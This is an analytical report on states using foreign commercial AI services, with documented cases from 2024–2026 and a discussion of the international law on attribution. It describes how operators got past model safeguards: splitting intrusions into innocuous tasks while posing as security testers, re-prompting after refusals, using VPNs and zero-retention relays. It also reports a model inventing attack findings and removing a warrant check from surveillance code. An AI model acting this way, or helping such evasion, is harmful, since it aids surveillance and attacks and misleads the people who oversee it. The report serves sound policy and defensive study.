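# State use of foreign commercial AI services and the norms that should govern it

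## What counts as state use of a foreign AI service

A state uses a foreign commercial AI service when one of its public bodies, or a person working for that body, does part of its work with an AI model run by a company in another country (the provider). Most of these services are general-purpose language models, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, which write text and computer code on request and can now carry out long tasks with little supervision. A foreign ministry that pays such a service for translations is a state user. So is a military intelligence unit that opens an account under a false name and asks for help with a phishing email (a message that tricks its reader into giving up a password).

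Almost everything the public knows about concealed use comes from the providers, mostly American ones. They report on their own services, so little is publicly known about what foreign agencies do with Chinese or European models.

### The first disclosures

Public disclosure of such use began on 14 February 2024, when Microsoft and OpenAI issued companion statements about five state-linked groups. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) announced that the company had closed the groups' accounts, and Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) gave more detail. Microsoft links the group it calls Forest Blizzard to Unit 26165 of Russian military intelligence, and Crimson Sandstorm to Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. The other three are Emerald Sleet, which is North Korean, and Charcoal Typhoon and Salmon Typhoon,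 which are Chinese. The groups made modest requests. Forest Blizzard asked about satellite communication protocols and radar imaging, Emerald Sleet looked for think tanks and experts on North Korea, and Salmon Typhoon used the model much like a search engine. OpenAI concluded that its models gave such users "only limited, incremental capabilities", and Microsoft had seen no new kind of attack.

To find these users, Microsoft began with computers and addresses that it had already tied to known hacking groups, then passed its findings to OpenAI. An agency with no history of hacking would not have shown up, so the five groups are a poor measure of how many states were using the service in 2023. Microsoft also published principles for cutting off such groups and warning other providers. Emilio Iasiello objected in OODA Loop's *Global AI Developers Need to Set Some Standards* that nobody had explained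 how those principles would apply to all states, including ones that Washington does not regard as adversaries.

*Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes malicious use before 2025 as mostly help with phishing, translation, research and malware. It says this changed with GTG-1002, an espionage campaign in which a Chinese state-sponsored group delegated an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work to an AI agent. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that by 2026 a Russian espionage group was running agents that rebuilt its malware whenever security software detected it.

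### User state, supplier state and target state

An operation can involve up to three states. The user state is the one whose agencies, or people working for them, use the service. The supplier state is the one whose law governs the provider. The target state is the one whose institutions or residents the operation is aimed at.

The user, supplier and target states are all different in a case from the Central African Republic. A Russian speaker in Bangui, the capital, used Claude to produce daily material for a local radio station, written to pass as the work of Central African journalists. Anthropic linked the operator to Politology, an influence organisation that it believes Russia's foreign intelligence service has controlled since late 2023. Russia is the user state, the United States the supplier state and the Central African Republic the target state. A state can be a target without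 its government objecting. Most of the material Anthropic sampled favoured the Central African government, and the operator prepared some of it for the presidency's spokesperson.

The user state and the target state are the same when an agency uses the service on its own population. Anthropic describes a user it associates with a municipal cyber police unit in China, who ran a system on Claude to monitor domestic opinion and query a government surveillance database. Only the supplier was foreign in that case, but a single investigation can find both domestic and foreign targets. A local state security bureau in the same cluster of accounts asked for the gathering point and route of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver, which makes Canada a target state too.

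### Routes to a hosted model

A hosted model runs on the provider's computers or a cloud company's. The user sends a request, known as a prompt, and receives the model's output, but never holds a copy of the model. The company that controls the computers can therefore log or filter requests, or switch off the service. How much the provider learns about those requests depends on whether they go to its own computers or a cloud company's.

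The simplest form of state use is through a consumer account. Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* lists names, email addresses, phone numbers and payment details among the data it collects, along with what users type and what they get back. Users can give a false identity. Anthropic blocks access from Iran, but staff of Iranian propaganda institutions registered with foreign phone numbers and virtual private networks (VPNs), which make traffic appear to come from another country. According to Anthropic, the content of their conversations revealed who they were, because they repeatedly named their institutions, locations and roles, and some of their documents carried official branding.

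Businesses and agencies more often use a programming interface (API), through which their own software sends requests. A secret string, the API key, identifies the paying customer. The provider knows that customer but may know nothing about the people using the customer's product. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which can include prompts and responses, for up to 30 days. But some customers have zero-data-retention terms, under which the provider does not store their content after processing it.

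Providers disagree about whether to accept that blind spot. A request to tidy up a script looks the same whether a student or an intelligence officer sends it, and Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives state-sponsored espionage as an example of misuse that becomes visible only across many requests. Since June 2026 the company has required 30 days' data retention for its strongest models, although its *Covered Models* describes a temporary exemption for eligible customers and a promised system that will let them hold the monitoring data in their own cloud storage. OpenAI was instead testing software in August 2026 that looks for patterns across related requests and sends the company only a narrow safety signal, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). OpenAI planned to start the rollout in September,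 according to its *Our commitment to zero data retention*.

Some evidence suggests that the gap is real. Anthropic found a platform serving dozens of life scientists, some with military affiliations, in countries where it does not offer Claude. The platform sent its traffic through American infrastructure and used a zero-retention service to hide the content. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator was back within days. The company cites such cases to support its own retention rule, so it has an interest in the conclusion. But an honest government customer would also have good reason to want zero retention, since few ministries would like a foreign company to keep logs of their prompts.

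A cloud reseller stands between the user and the model's developer. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells many developers' models through a service called Bedrock. It copies each model into accounts that the developer cannot enter, so developers have no access to Bedrock's logs or to customers' prompts and outputs, according to AWS's *Data protection*. For Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* says that AWS keeps all traffic for up to 30 days, may review whatever its classifiers flag, and does not share the retained data with the developer. Google Cloud also keeps such data in its own environment. With a separate product, Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic holds the retained data. Two agencies using the same model through the same cloud company can therefore be visible to different firms. On Bedrock, the developer that wrote the usage policy (the contractual rules on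 what customers may do) cannot read the traffic to check compliance.

When a contractor holds the account, the provider may have a real name and a valid payment card but not know that the contractor is working for a state agency. It then has to work out who the client is from the documents the contractor produces.

A stolen API key hides even more about the user, because the provider's records point to the key's rightful owner. Anthropic describes a hacktivist who ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys and mixed the traffic with the owners' own. Its other detailed cases of key theft involve criminals, and Anthropic does not show a state agency stealing keys. But stolen keys also supply unauthorised resellers, which pool them with fake accounts and sell access to users in blocked countries. One such relay carried traffic for more than a dozen unrelated customers, including someone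 drafting a grant application for a state-associated disease laboratory.

A state user can also reach a foreign service without choosing to. Anthropic reports that two Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot, forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude without telling them. The customers included engineers building a case-management system for a Chinese municipal police bureau, a computer operator working with data from an agency associated with Russia's defence ministry, and a person probably affiliated with the Chinese military. All of them thought they were using a Chinese model. They were state users of an American service if state use depends on where the model ran, but not if it depends on what the agency decided to do. Either way, there are two supplier states to consider. The account comes from Anthropic, which competes with both companies and accuses them of copying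 its models.

No route lets the provider see the whole operation. The operator in Bangui seems to have done most of the planning before typing any prompt. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot follow an influence campaign once it goes live, and depends on outside researchers and other companies to learn whether anyone read the material.

### Models that users run themselves

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, the numbers set during training that determine what the model does. Anyone with enough hardware can download them and run the model, and the developer then has no account to close and receives no logs. Some models need a lot of hardware. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up about 1.4 terabytes of memory at four bits each. A defence ministry can buy that much hardware more easily than a lone consultant can,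 though smaller models need far less.

The same model can be both open-weight and hosted. Moonshot also sells access to Kimi on computers it controls, and a customer who uses it that way is as exposed to Moonshot as a Claude user is to Anthropic. Agencies can also combine local and hosted models. Anthropic describes a Chinese defence researcher who ran a model on an internal network alongside Claude, and a consultant who used Claude to build a surveillance platform for Mali's intelligence service. The platform ran on local models, so Anthropic's ban could not reach it. In such cases a provider can stop further engineering help but cannot recall the finished product.

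### Three kinds of user, and the legal questions they raise

An open government customer signs up in its own name, so it is clear who is responsible. The legal questions concern the contract, data protection and the supplier state's export controls, which are laws that require a government licence before certain technology goes to foreign persons. These questions became urgent in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department required licences before Anthropic could provide its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones. InfoQ (2026) reported that AWS announced on 12 June that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users. Woodward and Rogoyski write that government users in allied countries lost the models without warning or any contractual remedy, and they call countries in this position "dependent states". Fable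 5, one of the two models, has since become generally available again. Use under an open contract can still be unlawful, for example when a police force uses the software in a way that breaks human rights law.

A concealed agency user is a public official who hides that fact from the provider. The concealment usually breaks the provider's terms, including its supported regions policy, which lists the countries where customers may use the service, but that breach is a matter between the provider and the account holder. Under international law, the acts of a state's own organs count as acts of the state, so the main difficulty is proving that the user belonged to the agency. Anthropic tied 16 accounts to two Iranian units, and it has high confidence that these were associated with paramilitary and domestic security bodies. Proof that the user belonged to the agency would not settle whether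 the operation wronged another state. If the agency was watching its own citizens at home, the obvious complaint would be under human rights law.

When the user is a contractor or consultant, the person must also be linked to the state, and in law that link depends on what the state instructed or controlled. The evidence can be thin. Anthropic has only low confidence that the person who tried to recruit informants on Uyghur fighters in Syria was a contractor for Chinese state security, and medium confidence that a contractor produced a series of briefings on Chinese dissidents for government clients. A team of Russian freelancers building software for attack drones claimed to have money from the defence ministry, but Anthropic could not verify this and judged that the team was not a state entity. Enforcement is also weak, because a ban falls on the contractor and the agency can hire another.

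Some uses that look political do not count as state use on present evidence. A French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites, but Anthropic found no sign that any government directed the work. State-funded science is harder to classify. In one 30-day sweep, Anthropic counted roughly 35 research efforts associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions, and most were ordinary civilian science. A public laboratory is literally a state user, but its work raises the same concerns as use by intelligence, police or military bodies only when it serves such a body or has a plausible weapons application.

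### Who should set the limits

There are four views on who or what should govern state use of foreign AI services. One is that international law already sets the limits, because a state is responsible for what its organs do, whichever company's tools they use. A second leaves the decision to the supplier state, which can license access, as the United States did in June 2026, or forbid dealings with named users. A third relies on the providers, which write the terms of use, often detect misuse before any government does and can close an account the same day. The fourth comes from Woodward and Rogoyski, who start from the position of dependent states and argue for negotiated guarantees of access, with open-weight models as a backup if the guarantees fail.

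## Documented cases from 2024 to 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI supply most of the detailed cases and choose what to publish. Anthropic calls its 2026 cases "the most notable and novel threat activity" it has found, and says they are not typical misuse. The companies' cases show what state users have tried and sometimes achieved, but not how many agencies use these services. Most involve China, Russia and Iran, partly because users there are easiest to catch. Neither company serves customers in China, so an official there breaks the rules just by opening an account.

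### Espionage

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company labelled GTG-1002, misused its models in an operation detected in mid-September 2025. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful break-ins.

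The group had built software that divided each attack into small technical jobs and gave them to many copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Each job looked legitimate on its own, and the operators pretended to be doing defensive security testing. People picked the targets and decided when to move from reconnaissance to breaking in, whether to use stolen passwords, and what data to take. In one example, the model spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

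The estimate that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the work is based on the pace and volume of requests, which peaked at several operations a second. It measures the amount of work, not its quality or the model's share of the important decisions. Claude often overstated its results and sometimes invented them, reporting passwords that did not work and presenting public information as a major discovery. The operators had to check everything, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The company spent ten days mapping the campaign, closing accounts as it found them and notifying affected organisations. The group appears to have routinely handed its access to other teams once the first intrusion was complete.

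A Russian group got considerably more from the same service. Anthropic disrupted GTG-20006 sometime between December 2025 and August 2026, and says its evidence is consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for a Russian espionage group. The company identified more than 20 target organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, including ministries, intelligence bodies, embassies and defence manufacturers. The group took mail records from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office. It copied the mailboxes of at least two drone component makers and stole the development kit for a drone's vision system, which it spent several days taking apart. It also took more than 300,000 national identity records and registry data on over half a million companies from a government technology authority in North Africa.

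A person made each targeting decision in the Russian operation, so it was less autonomous than GTG-1002 by that measure, but its confirmed thefts look worse. Anthropic reports more generally that several of the most serious compromises in its 2026 cases came from operations in which a human directed every step. AI mostly helped the Russian group persist. Its agents rebuilt malware that had been detected, so a new detection no longer delayed the group much. In July 2026, Microsoft published its own account of how the group reached targets through hotel Wi-Fi, which provides a partial outside check on this case.

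Other espionage cases are closer to the modest requests of early 2024. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes accounts that used ChatGPT for phishing and scripting, in a pattern consistent with Chinese intelligence requirements. Their activity overlapped with that of groups already tracked by the security firms Proofpoint and Volexity. In at least one instance, the email address behind a ChatGPT account had reportedly also sent phishing messages, so OpenAI's records are not the only evidence for the link.

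OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes what looks like an attempt to recruit American officials. Users who were probably in mainland China drafted emails from "Nimbus Hub Consulting", supposedly a Hong Kong consultancy, offering lucrative advisory work to state-level officials and to policy analysts in business and finance. They also asked the model where federal agencies had offices and how to install face-swapping software. OpenAI thought the emails resembled an approach by a foreign intelligence service. It could not tell whether the users sent them, and saw no sign of a reply.

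It can also be hard to tell whether a state is behind an operation that looks like state espionage. Anthropic traced GTG-10007, which targeted about 50 organisations, to Chinese speakers who were probably living in Changsha. Two of them were computing undergraduates, one of whom was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at a Chinese security company. The group took citizens' names, phone numbers and addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia, and ran thirteen AI agents on a schedule to collect public material, including from US military websites. The collection matched Chinese state priorities, but Anthropic does not name a client.

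Google has also seen attackers make more use of autonomous systems. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), which covers Gemini and other companies' tools, describes a shift among attackers in general, including criminals, from basic prompting to frameworks in which several agents work together.

### Surveillance

Between January and July 2026, Anthropic found cases in which its model was used for surveillance. Most of the users gave the model work that trained analysts or programmers could have done, and so needed far fewer of them. According to Anthropic, a Chinese unit that gathers intelligence on religious groups had shrunk from many teams of analysts to a single office, which used an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. Its targets included Catholic cardinals across Asia, the leaders of the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan, Tibetan exiles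 and Falun Gong practitioners. The template for each file had a place for "grab handles", meaning anything that could serve as leverage over the person.

**Chinese police and state security (GTG-14021).** This cluster covers three users with links to local security bodies. The municipal cyber police unit described earlier used Claude for daily reports on politically sensitive incidents. A police academy student asked for a weekly report on "stability maintenance", the party-state's term for suppressing unrest. Claude first refused, but after further prompting produced guidance that named ten private citizens for "control" through measures including coercive questioning and close monitoring of their movements. Anthropic does not report what happened to the ten people.

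The third user, a local state security bureau, produced daily briefings on dissidents and civil society groups abroad. It asked for details of the Vancouver march, Uyghur cultural events in Turkey, and film screenings by the Oslo Freedom Forum, a human rights conference. It then wrote up its method as a manual, including a prompt telling Claude to act as an intelligence analyst for the Chinese state. Anthropic admits that its safeguards were uneven in these cases, and that in one the model complied over many sessions without any intervention.

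**Recruiting informants in Syria (GTG-14010).** This operation targeted Uyghur fighters who had recently joined the new Syrian army, in units that China designates as terrorist. The user, probably a contractor, had material from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels, and used Claude to find people with access to those units who might be open to recruitment. The user favoured candidates who were short of money or separated from their families. The user also singled out targets with relatives still in Xinjiang, and putting pressure on targets through those relatives works only with the help of security services inside China.

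The approaches continued for several days and included offers of payment for information. The user spoke no Arabic, so Claude drafted messages in Syrian dialect and translated the replies as they came in. It declined some requests, including one for help with covert interrogation. Anthropic does not say that anyone agreed to inform.

**The Iranian "Arman" system (GTG-34007).** The two Iranian units behind the 16 banned accounts shared no code or staff, but both fed Arman, a central case-management system. Each person's file in Arman held a national identity number, beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts, and had a tab labelled "action". One unit, which claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year, had Claude build a new front end for the system. The unit also analysed 155,216 tweets and picked out 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. The other unit, in the city of Qom,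 relied on Claude for its software engineering. Its products included a browser extension that posed as a prayer-times tool and harvested the identities of social media users. The unit finished and deployed the extension before Anthropic banned the accounts.

**Mali's "Lakana 360" (GTG-50027).** Lakana 360, a platform for Mali's intelligence service, is the largest surveillance system in the record. One consultant with a single Claude subscription seems to have built it. It covers about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks and collects call records, text messages and voice calls. It can recognise a speaker who changes SIM cards, and it flags people who use encryption. Malian law requires a court order for some of these records. At the consultant's request, Claude removed the warrant requirement from the part of the system that writes an intelligence file on any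 phone number.

The platform continued to exist after Anthropic banned the consultant, which matters because the US State Department and Human Rights Watch have documented Malian security services detaining and abducting opposition figures and journalists.

In both the Iranian and the Malian cases, the harm came mostly through ordinary-looking software work. Claude refused the Iranian units' explicit requests for profiling and propaganda, but Anthropic's safeguards let through many requests to build the surveillance tools. Claude also refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from another Iranian user, who was developing malware against people inside Iran, but the user had more success with smaller tasks. A provider that counts refusals could therefore overestimate its safeguards.

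OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes an earlier case in which Chinese government entities asked ChatGPT to help with a proposal for an "early warning" system to track travel by people the authorities classed as Uyghur-related and high-risk. In a newer case, a user whose vocabulary suggested a connection to China's public security system asked for a design for software to collect "harmful" posts by "key persons". The model gave about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data, but none on collecting it.

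### Influence operations

Both companies rate influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from one to six, where one means the material stayed within a single community on one platform. Most of the operations they describe reached few real people.

The Russian operation in the Central African Republic (GTG-04001) is an exception, because its operator already had a radio station. Radio Lengo Songo broadcasts on FM in Bangui, and according to the research project All Eyes on Wagner, the Russian mercenary group Wagner set it up and funded it in 2017. The operator produced daily pro-Russian and anti-French items for the station. Claude also drafted employment contracts that demanded loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, and scored employees' articles to help decide whom to dismiss. The operator also forged documents from the gendarmerie and the defence ministry, and kept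 updated records on opposition politicians. Naming real people as militants could have led the security forces to act against them. Claude refused to help with this, so the operator attributed such claims to anonymous sources. Anthropic rated the operation at four on the scale. It had begun investigating after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, whose work independently confirmed who was involved.

OpenAI's most detailed case concerns a user connected to Chinese law enforcement. In mid-October 2025 the user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister, who had criticised human rights conditions in Inner Mongolia. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later the same user asked it to polish a status report on the campaign, so the operation had evidently gone ahead with other tools. OpenAI searched for a hashtag from the report and found it on several platforms,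 attached to memes about Takaichi's supposed far-right links. Hardly anyone had seen them. The YouTube videos had single-digit views, and the most popular meme on Pixiv, a Japanese art site, had 108.

The user's other reports described a much larger programme of "cyber special operations" against critics of the Chinese Communist Party, with 300 operators in one province and equivalent teams elsewhere. Those teams had experimented with Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, on local machines. OpenAI cannot confirm most of this, and an official reporting to superiors may exaggerate. But some claims match public evidence. For example, the user described a fake obituary and gravestone photographs for the dissident Jie Lijian, and Voice of America had reported on such a hoax in 2023.

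Audience figures are a poor guide to the harm in this case, because a campaign meant to frighten one person does not need an audience. By the user's own count, one unit made over 50,000 posts on Western platforms, of which fewer than 150 received more than 300 shares or comments. The posts failed as propaganda, but the same reports claimed that harassment had led some dissidents to post less or give up altogether, and that operators had posed as US immigration officials to warn one of them off.

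Providers have also acted against a government on good terms with Washington, that of the United Arab Emirates. In case GTG-84002, Anthropic linked a user with high confidence to UAE officials. The user's operation aimed to discredit the Muslim Brotherhood and protect the UAE from criticism over the war in Sudan. It had about 300 fake influencer accounts and a front organisation that copied the identity of a real Swiss one, and it compiled files on UN human rights experts who had criticised the UAE. The user also wrote testimony for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council as if they were independent witnesses. Anthropic is inconsistent about the outcome. Its overview of trends refers to ghost-written testimony "delivered in a live UN Human Rights Council session", but in the case study the company says it cannot confirm whether any of the testimony reached its intended audience.

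In June 2026 OpenAI disclosed a campaign by users who were probably on the social media team of a private Chinese technology company whose clients include provincial governments. Posing as ordinary Americans, they complained on X that data centres were driving up household electricity bills. OpenAI gave the campaign a rating of one, the lowest on the scale. OpenAI needs data centres and would benefit if people came to see opposition to them as foreign propaganda, but it describes the debate over data centres as legitimate and the campaign as a failure.

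OpenAI's next report, in October 2026, concerned operations that hid behind invented journalists and researchers. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, describes a supposed research centre in Latin America that Russian operatives appeared to control through a false identity. The centre hired local people, who did much of the research and seem not to have known whom they were working for. Material produced with ChatGPT included fake leaked documents. The campaign mainly aimed to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* reports that in the Iranian operation, fake journalists planted articles and users posted comments in bulk.

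A user working for Rybar, a Russian propaganda network, had ChatGPT write seven tweets from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on different X accounts. The most-viewed tweet had over 150,000 views and came from an account with more than 600,000 followers. The least-viewed had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. Since the tweets came from the same prompt, their reach probably depended far more on the accounts than on the text. Anthropic's cases fit this explanation, because material travelled furthest when established state media carried it.

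### Weapons and military targeting

A user in China worked with Claude on an anti-torpedo system (GTG-17001). The user was drafting a proposal of more than 200 pages and a specification for the fire-control system, which aims and times the weapon. Claude reviewed each draft as a hostile expert, and the user revised the text in response. Claude also wrote parts of the control software and used public information to compare the system with American ones. Anthropic believes the user was associated with a Chinese defence manufacturer that hoped to sell to the navy, but could not identify the company. The work it describes consisted of paperwork and some code, but a model that shortens the approval process could still bring a weapon into service sooner.

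Another Chinese case (GTG-17002) has a clearer military connection. A defence researcher linked to the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Sciences and other institutions used Claude to build about 16 software modules for planning attacks on air defences. The software ranked targets and worked out how to assign jamming aircraft to them over multi-day campaigns. During the project, the researcher changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan, including air bases, missile batteries and a command bunker. This was simulation software, and Anthropic reports no use of it in an actual operation.

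An Iranian user (GTG-30005) compiled handbooks on US naval forces from public sources. The handbooks included a list of personnel taken from captions of military photographs. The same account designed parts of a domestic surveillance platform for the Iranian state that combined number-plate recognition with intercepted mobile phone identifiers. Anthropic banned the account and passed what it knew to government authorities.

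Only one of the weapons cases led to a live test. A group in northern Yemen (GTG-87001) used Claude to write guidance software for a rocket, then test-fired the rocket. The test seems to have failed, since the group returned to Claude within hours to find out why. Anthropic has no evidence that the group fielded a working weapon, and does not say whether a government or armed movement was behind the group.

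### The main cases side by side

In every case below, the provider shut down the activity it could see on its own service. The last column gives what else is known about the result.

| User | Task | Target | Provider | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese state-sponsored group (GTG-1002), 2025 | Breaking into networks and stealing data | About 30 organisations in several countries | Anthropic | A handful of confirmed break-ins; some invented findings |
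| Russian espionage group (GTG-20006), 2025–26 | Phishing, malware and data theft | More than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe | Anthropic | Theft of mailboxes, drone technology and identity records |
| Probable Chinese recruiters, disclosed 2026 | Drafting emails from a fake consultancy | US state officials and policy analysts | OpenAI | No known replies |
| Chinese police and state security users (GTG-14021), 2026 | Monitoring opinion and briefing on dissidents | Chinese citizens; activists in Canada, Turkey and elsewhere | Anthropic | Ten citizens named for "control"; consequences unknown |
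| Probable Chinese contractor (GTG-14010), 2026 | Recruiting informants | People close to Uyghur fighters in Syria | Anthropic | Approaches made; no reported recruit |
| Two Iranian security units (GTG-34007), 2026 | Building surveillance tools and analysing posts | Iranians at home and abroad | Anthropic | Tools in use before the ban |
| Consultant to Mali's intelligence service (GTG-50027), 2026 | Engineering the Lakana 360 platform | About 25 million SIM cards in Mali | Anthropic | Platform still running on local models |
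| Russian operator in Bangui (GTG-04001), disclosed 2026 | Writing radio items and forging documents | Central African public and opposition | Anthropic | Daily broadcasts on FM radio |
| User linked to Chinese law enforcement, 2025 | Planning and reporting on covert campaigns | Japan's Sanae Takaichi; Chinese dissidents | OpenAI | Campaign went ahead after a refusal; tiny audience in Japan |
| User linked to UAE officials (GTG-84002), 2026 | Running fake accounts and writing UN testimony | Muslim Brotherhood; UN experts | Anthropic | Conflicting statements on whether the testimony was heard |
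| Probable contractor for Chinese provincial governments, disclosed 2026 | Writing posts against data centres | US public | OpenAI | Little or no engagement |
| User linked to a Chinese defence manufacturer (GTG-17001), disclosed 2026 | Drafting an anti-torpedo specification | Intended for the Chinese navy | Anthropic | Documents and partial software; no known weapon |
| Chinese military researcher (GTG-17002), disclosed 2026 | Building software to plan attacks on air defences | Simulated targets in Taiwan | Anthropic | Twelve versions of the software; no known operational use |

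## The view that existing international law and UN norms are enough

On the first of the four views, a state's use of a rented AI model calls for no new rule. International law governs what states do to one another and to the people under their authority, and most of it applies whatever equipment they use. In 1996 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, advised that the UN Charter's rules on force apply "regardless of the weapons employed". By the same reasoning, a state that shuts down another's power grid commits the same wrong whether its officers wrote the code, bought it from a broker or had Claude write it. The state is responsible even if an AI agent did most of the work, because the agent is its instrument.

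A state's obligations under international law stay the same when it changes supplier or moves to an open-weight model. A usage policy applies only on the provider's service, and a licensing rule works only on companies the supplier state can reach. International law also binds supplier states, which matters to governments that do not want the US government or a company in San Francisco to decide what other countries' agencies may do. General rules also stay applicable longer than rules written for one technology. A treaty on chatbots signed in early 2024 would hardly have covered the agents that state hackers were running two years later.

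Many governments hold some version of this view. At a UN meeting in July 2026, the European Union called international law "fit for purpose in this digital age", according to the *EU Statement* (2026) from the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service. South Korea and Ireland expressed similar views in the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026), an automatic and unofficial transcript. Later that day, the United States said it would not support any language suggesting a need for new binding obligations, according to another United Nations transcript.

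### The UN framework

In 2015 a UN group of experts from 20 governments agreed on eleven norms for how states should use information and communications technologies. They include protecting critical infrastructure, reporting software flaws and not harming other countries' computer emergency response teams. UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, describes the norms as voluntary and non-binding, and says diplomats still confuse them with mandatory rules.

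Three of the norms bear directly on rented AI. Under the attribution norm, states should consider "all relevant information, including the larger context of the event" when an incident occurs. Under the territory norm, they "should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for internationally wrongful acts". Under the human rights norm, they should "guarantee full respect for human rights, including the right to freedom of expression". The 2015 report also covers proxies, meaning outsiders who act for a state. Chatham House, a London think tank that has studied Russia's use of proxies, quotes the report's instruction that states "must not use proxies to commit internationally wrongful acts". The report uses "must" because a state cannot escape a binding obligation by hiring someone else to break it.

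A later group of experts explained the norms in more detail in a United Nations report (2021). They cautioned that an operation's origin in a state's territory or infrastructure may not be enough by itself to attribute the operation to that state. They expected a state to take reasonable steps once it learns of a wrongful operation on its territory, or once someone notifies it in good faith, but did not expect it to monitor everything. They also warned that arbitrary or unlawful mass surveillance can damage human rights, especially privacy. This guidance suits hosted models quite well, although the experts were not writing about them.

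An Open-ended Working Group that every UN member could join finished its work in July 2025. Its final report, the United Nations' *Developments in the field of information and telecommunications* (2025), kept the eleven norms and set out the design of a permanent successor to the group. According to a summary by IISD, a research institute that covers UN negotiations, the report noted that AI was expanding development opportunities and that AI systems needed to be safe and secure. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* (2026) points out that the group had no mandate to address AI as a separate subject.

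The successor, called the Global Mechanism, held its first substantive session on 20–24 July 2026. It meets every year, reviews its working methods every five years and decides by consensus, so any state can block a decision. Two smaller groups, one on specific security problems and one on helping states build expertise, will meet for the first time on 7–11 December, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. The mechanism's first chair also co-chairs a separate UN dialogue on AI governance, which EU Cyber Direct sees as an opportunity to connect two debates that have mostly been separate.

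Speakers repeatedly raised AI in July, usually as a way to make familiar attacks faster or easier. The Netherlands warned, according to a United Nations transcript, that language models help people write phishing messages and find unknown software flaws, and that AI agents were speeding this up. The EU said new models were being used to exploit such flaws almost as soon as they become known, according to the United Nations transcript for the opening day. New Zealand wanted the mechanism to cover only AI's effects on cybersecurity and leave AI governance to other UN bodies. The digital rights group Access Now's *Oral statement at the United Nations Global Mechanism on ICT Security* also argued against duplicating those bodies' work.

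Pakistan came closer to addressing rented services. According to another United Nations transcript, it told delegates that states had repurposed commercial hardware, cloud infrastructure and software for military or intelligence operations, and that this made oversight very difficult. But it proposed guardrails for offensive cyber capabilities and commercial surveillance tools, and a general-purpose AI model does not clearly fall into either category, even when an intelligence service uses it to build such tools.

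### When an operation counts as the state's own act

A state is legally responsible for an operation only if the operation counts as the state's own act and breaks one of its obligations. The usual guide is a set of articles that the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. The articles are not a treaty, but international courts treat many of them as customary law, meaning rules that are binding because states generally follow them and accept them as law.

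**State organs (article 4).** Conduct is easiest to attribute to a state when the person is an agency employee. The conduct of any state organ is an act of the state, and organs include every person or body with that status in domestic law, however junior. An employee who exceeds their authority still acts for the state when acting in an official capacity. So an officer of a Chinese state security bureau who asks Claude for the route of a march in Vancouver acts for China, even if the bureau forbids its staff to use foreign AI. Using the same account to plan a family holiday would be private conduct. Opening the account under a false name makes the link to the state harder to prove but does not change the rule.

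**Delegated authority (article 5).** A private company can also act for the state when domestic law gives it governmental powers and it is using them. A contractor with a statutory power to intercept calls might qualify, but one with only a contract to supply software would not. Chatham House considers the test hard to meet for hackers who work for a state, since someone would have to show that national law empowered them.

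Article 8 attributes a person's conduct to a state if the person acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. Most contractors fall under this article, if they fall under any. Instructions are enough on their own, so if a Chinese security bureau told the person looking for informants in Syria to do so, a court would not need to ask how closely the bureau supervised that person.

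If no instruction can be proved, the next question is whether the state controlled the group, and the ICJ's test for control is strict. In its 1986 Nicaragua judgment, the court found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the Contra rebels, but it did not attribute their abuses to the United States. That would have required "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses took place. A tribunal for the former Yugoslavia later accepted a looser test of "overall control" for organised armed groups, but the ICJ kept its own test in 2007. On Chatham House's reading, a state does not meet the ICJ's test merely by funding a group, suggesting targets or ignoring what it does. Payment from the defence ministry, if there was any, would therefore not be enough to attribute the Russian freelancers' work on drone software to Russia. The match between the Changsha group's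 targets and Chinese priorities is even weaker evidence of state control.

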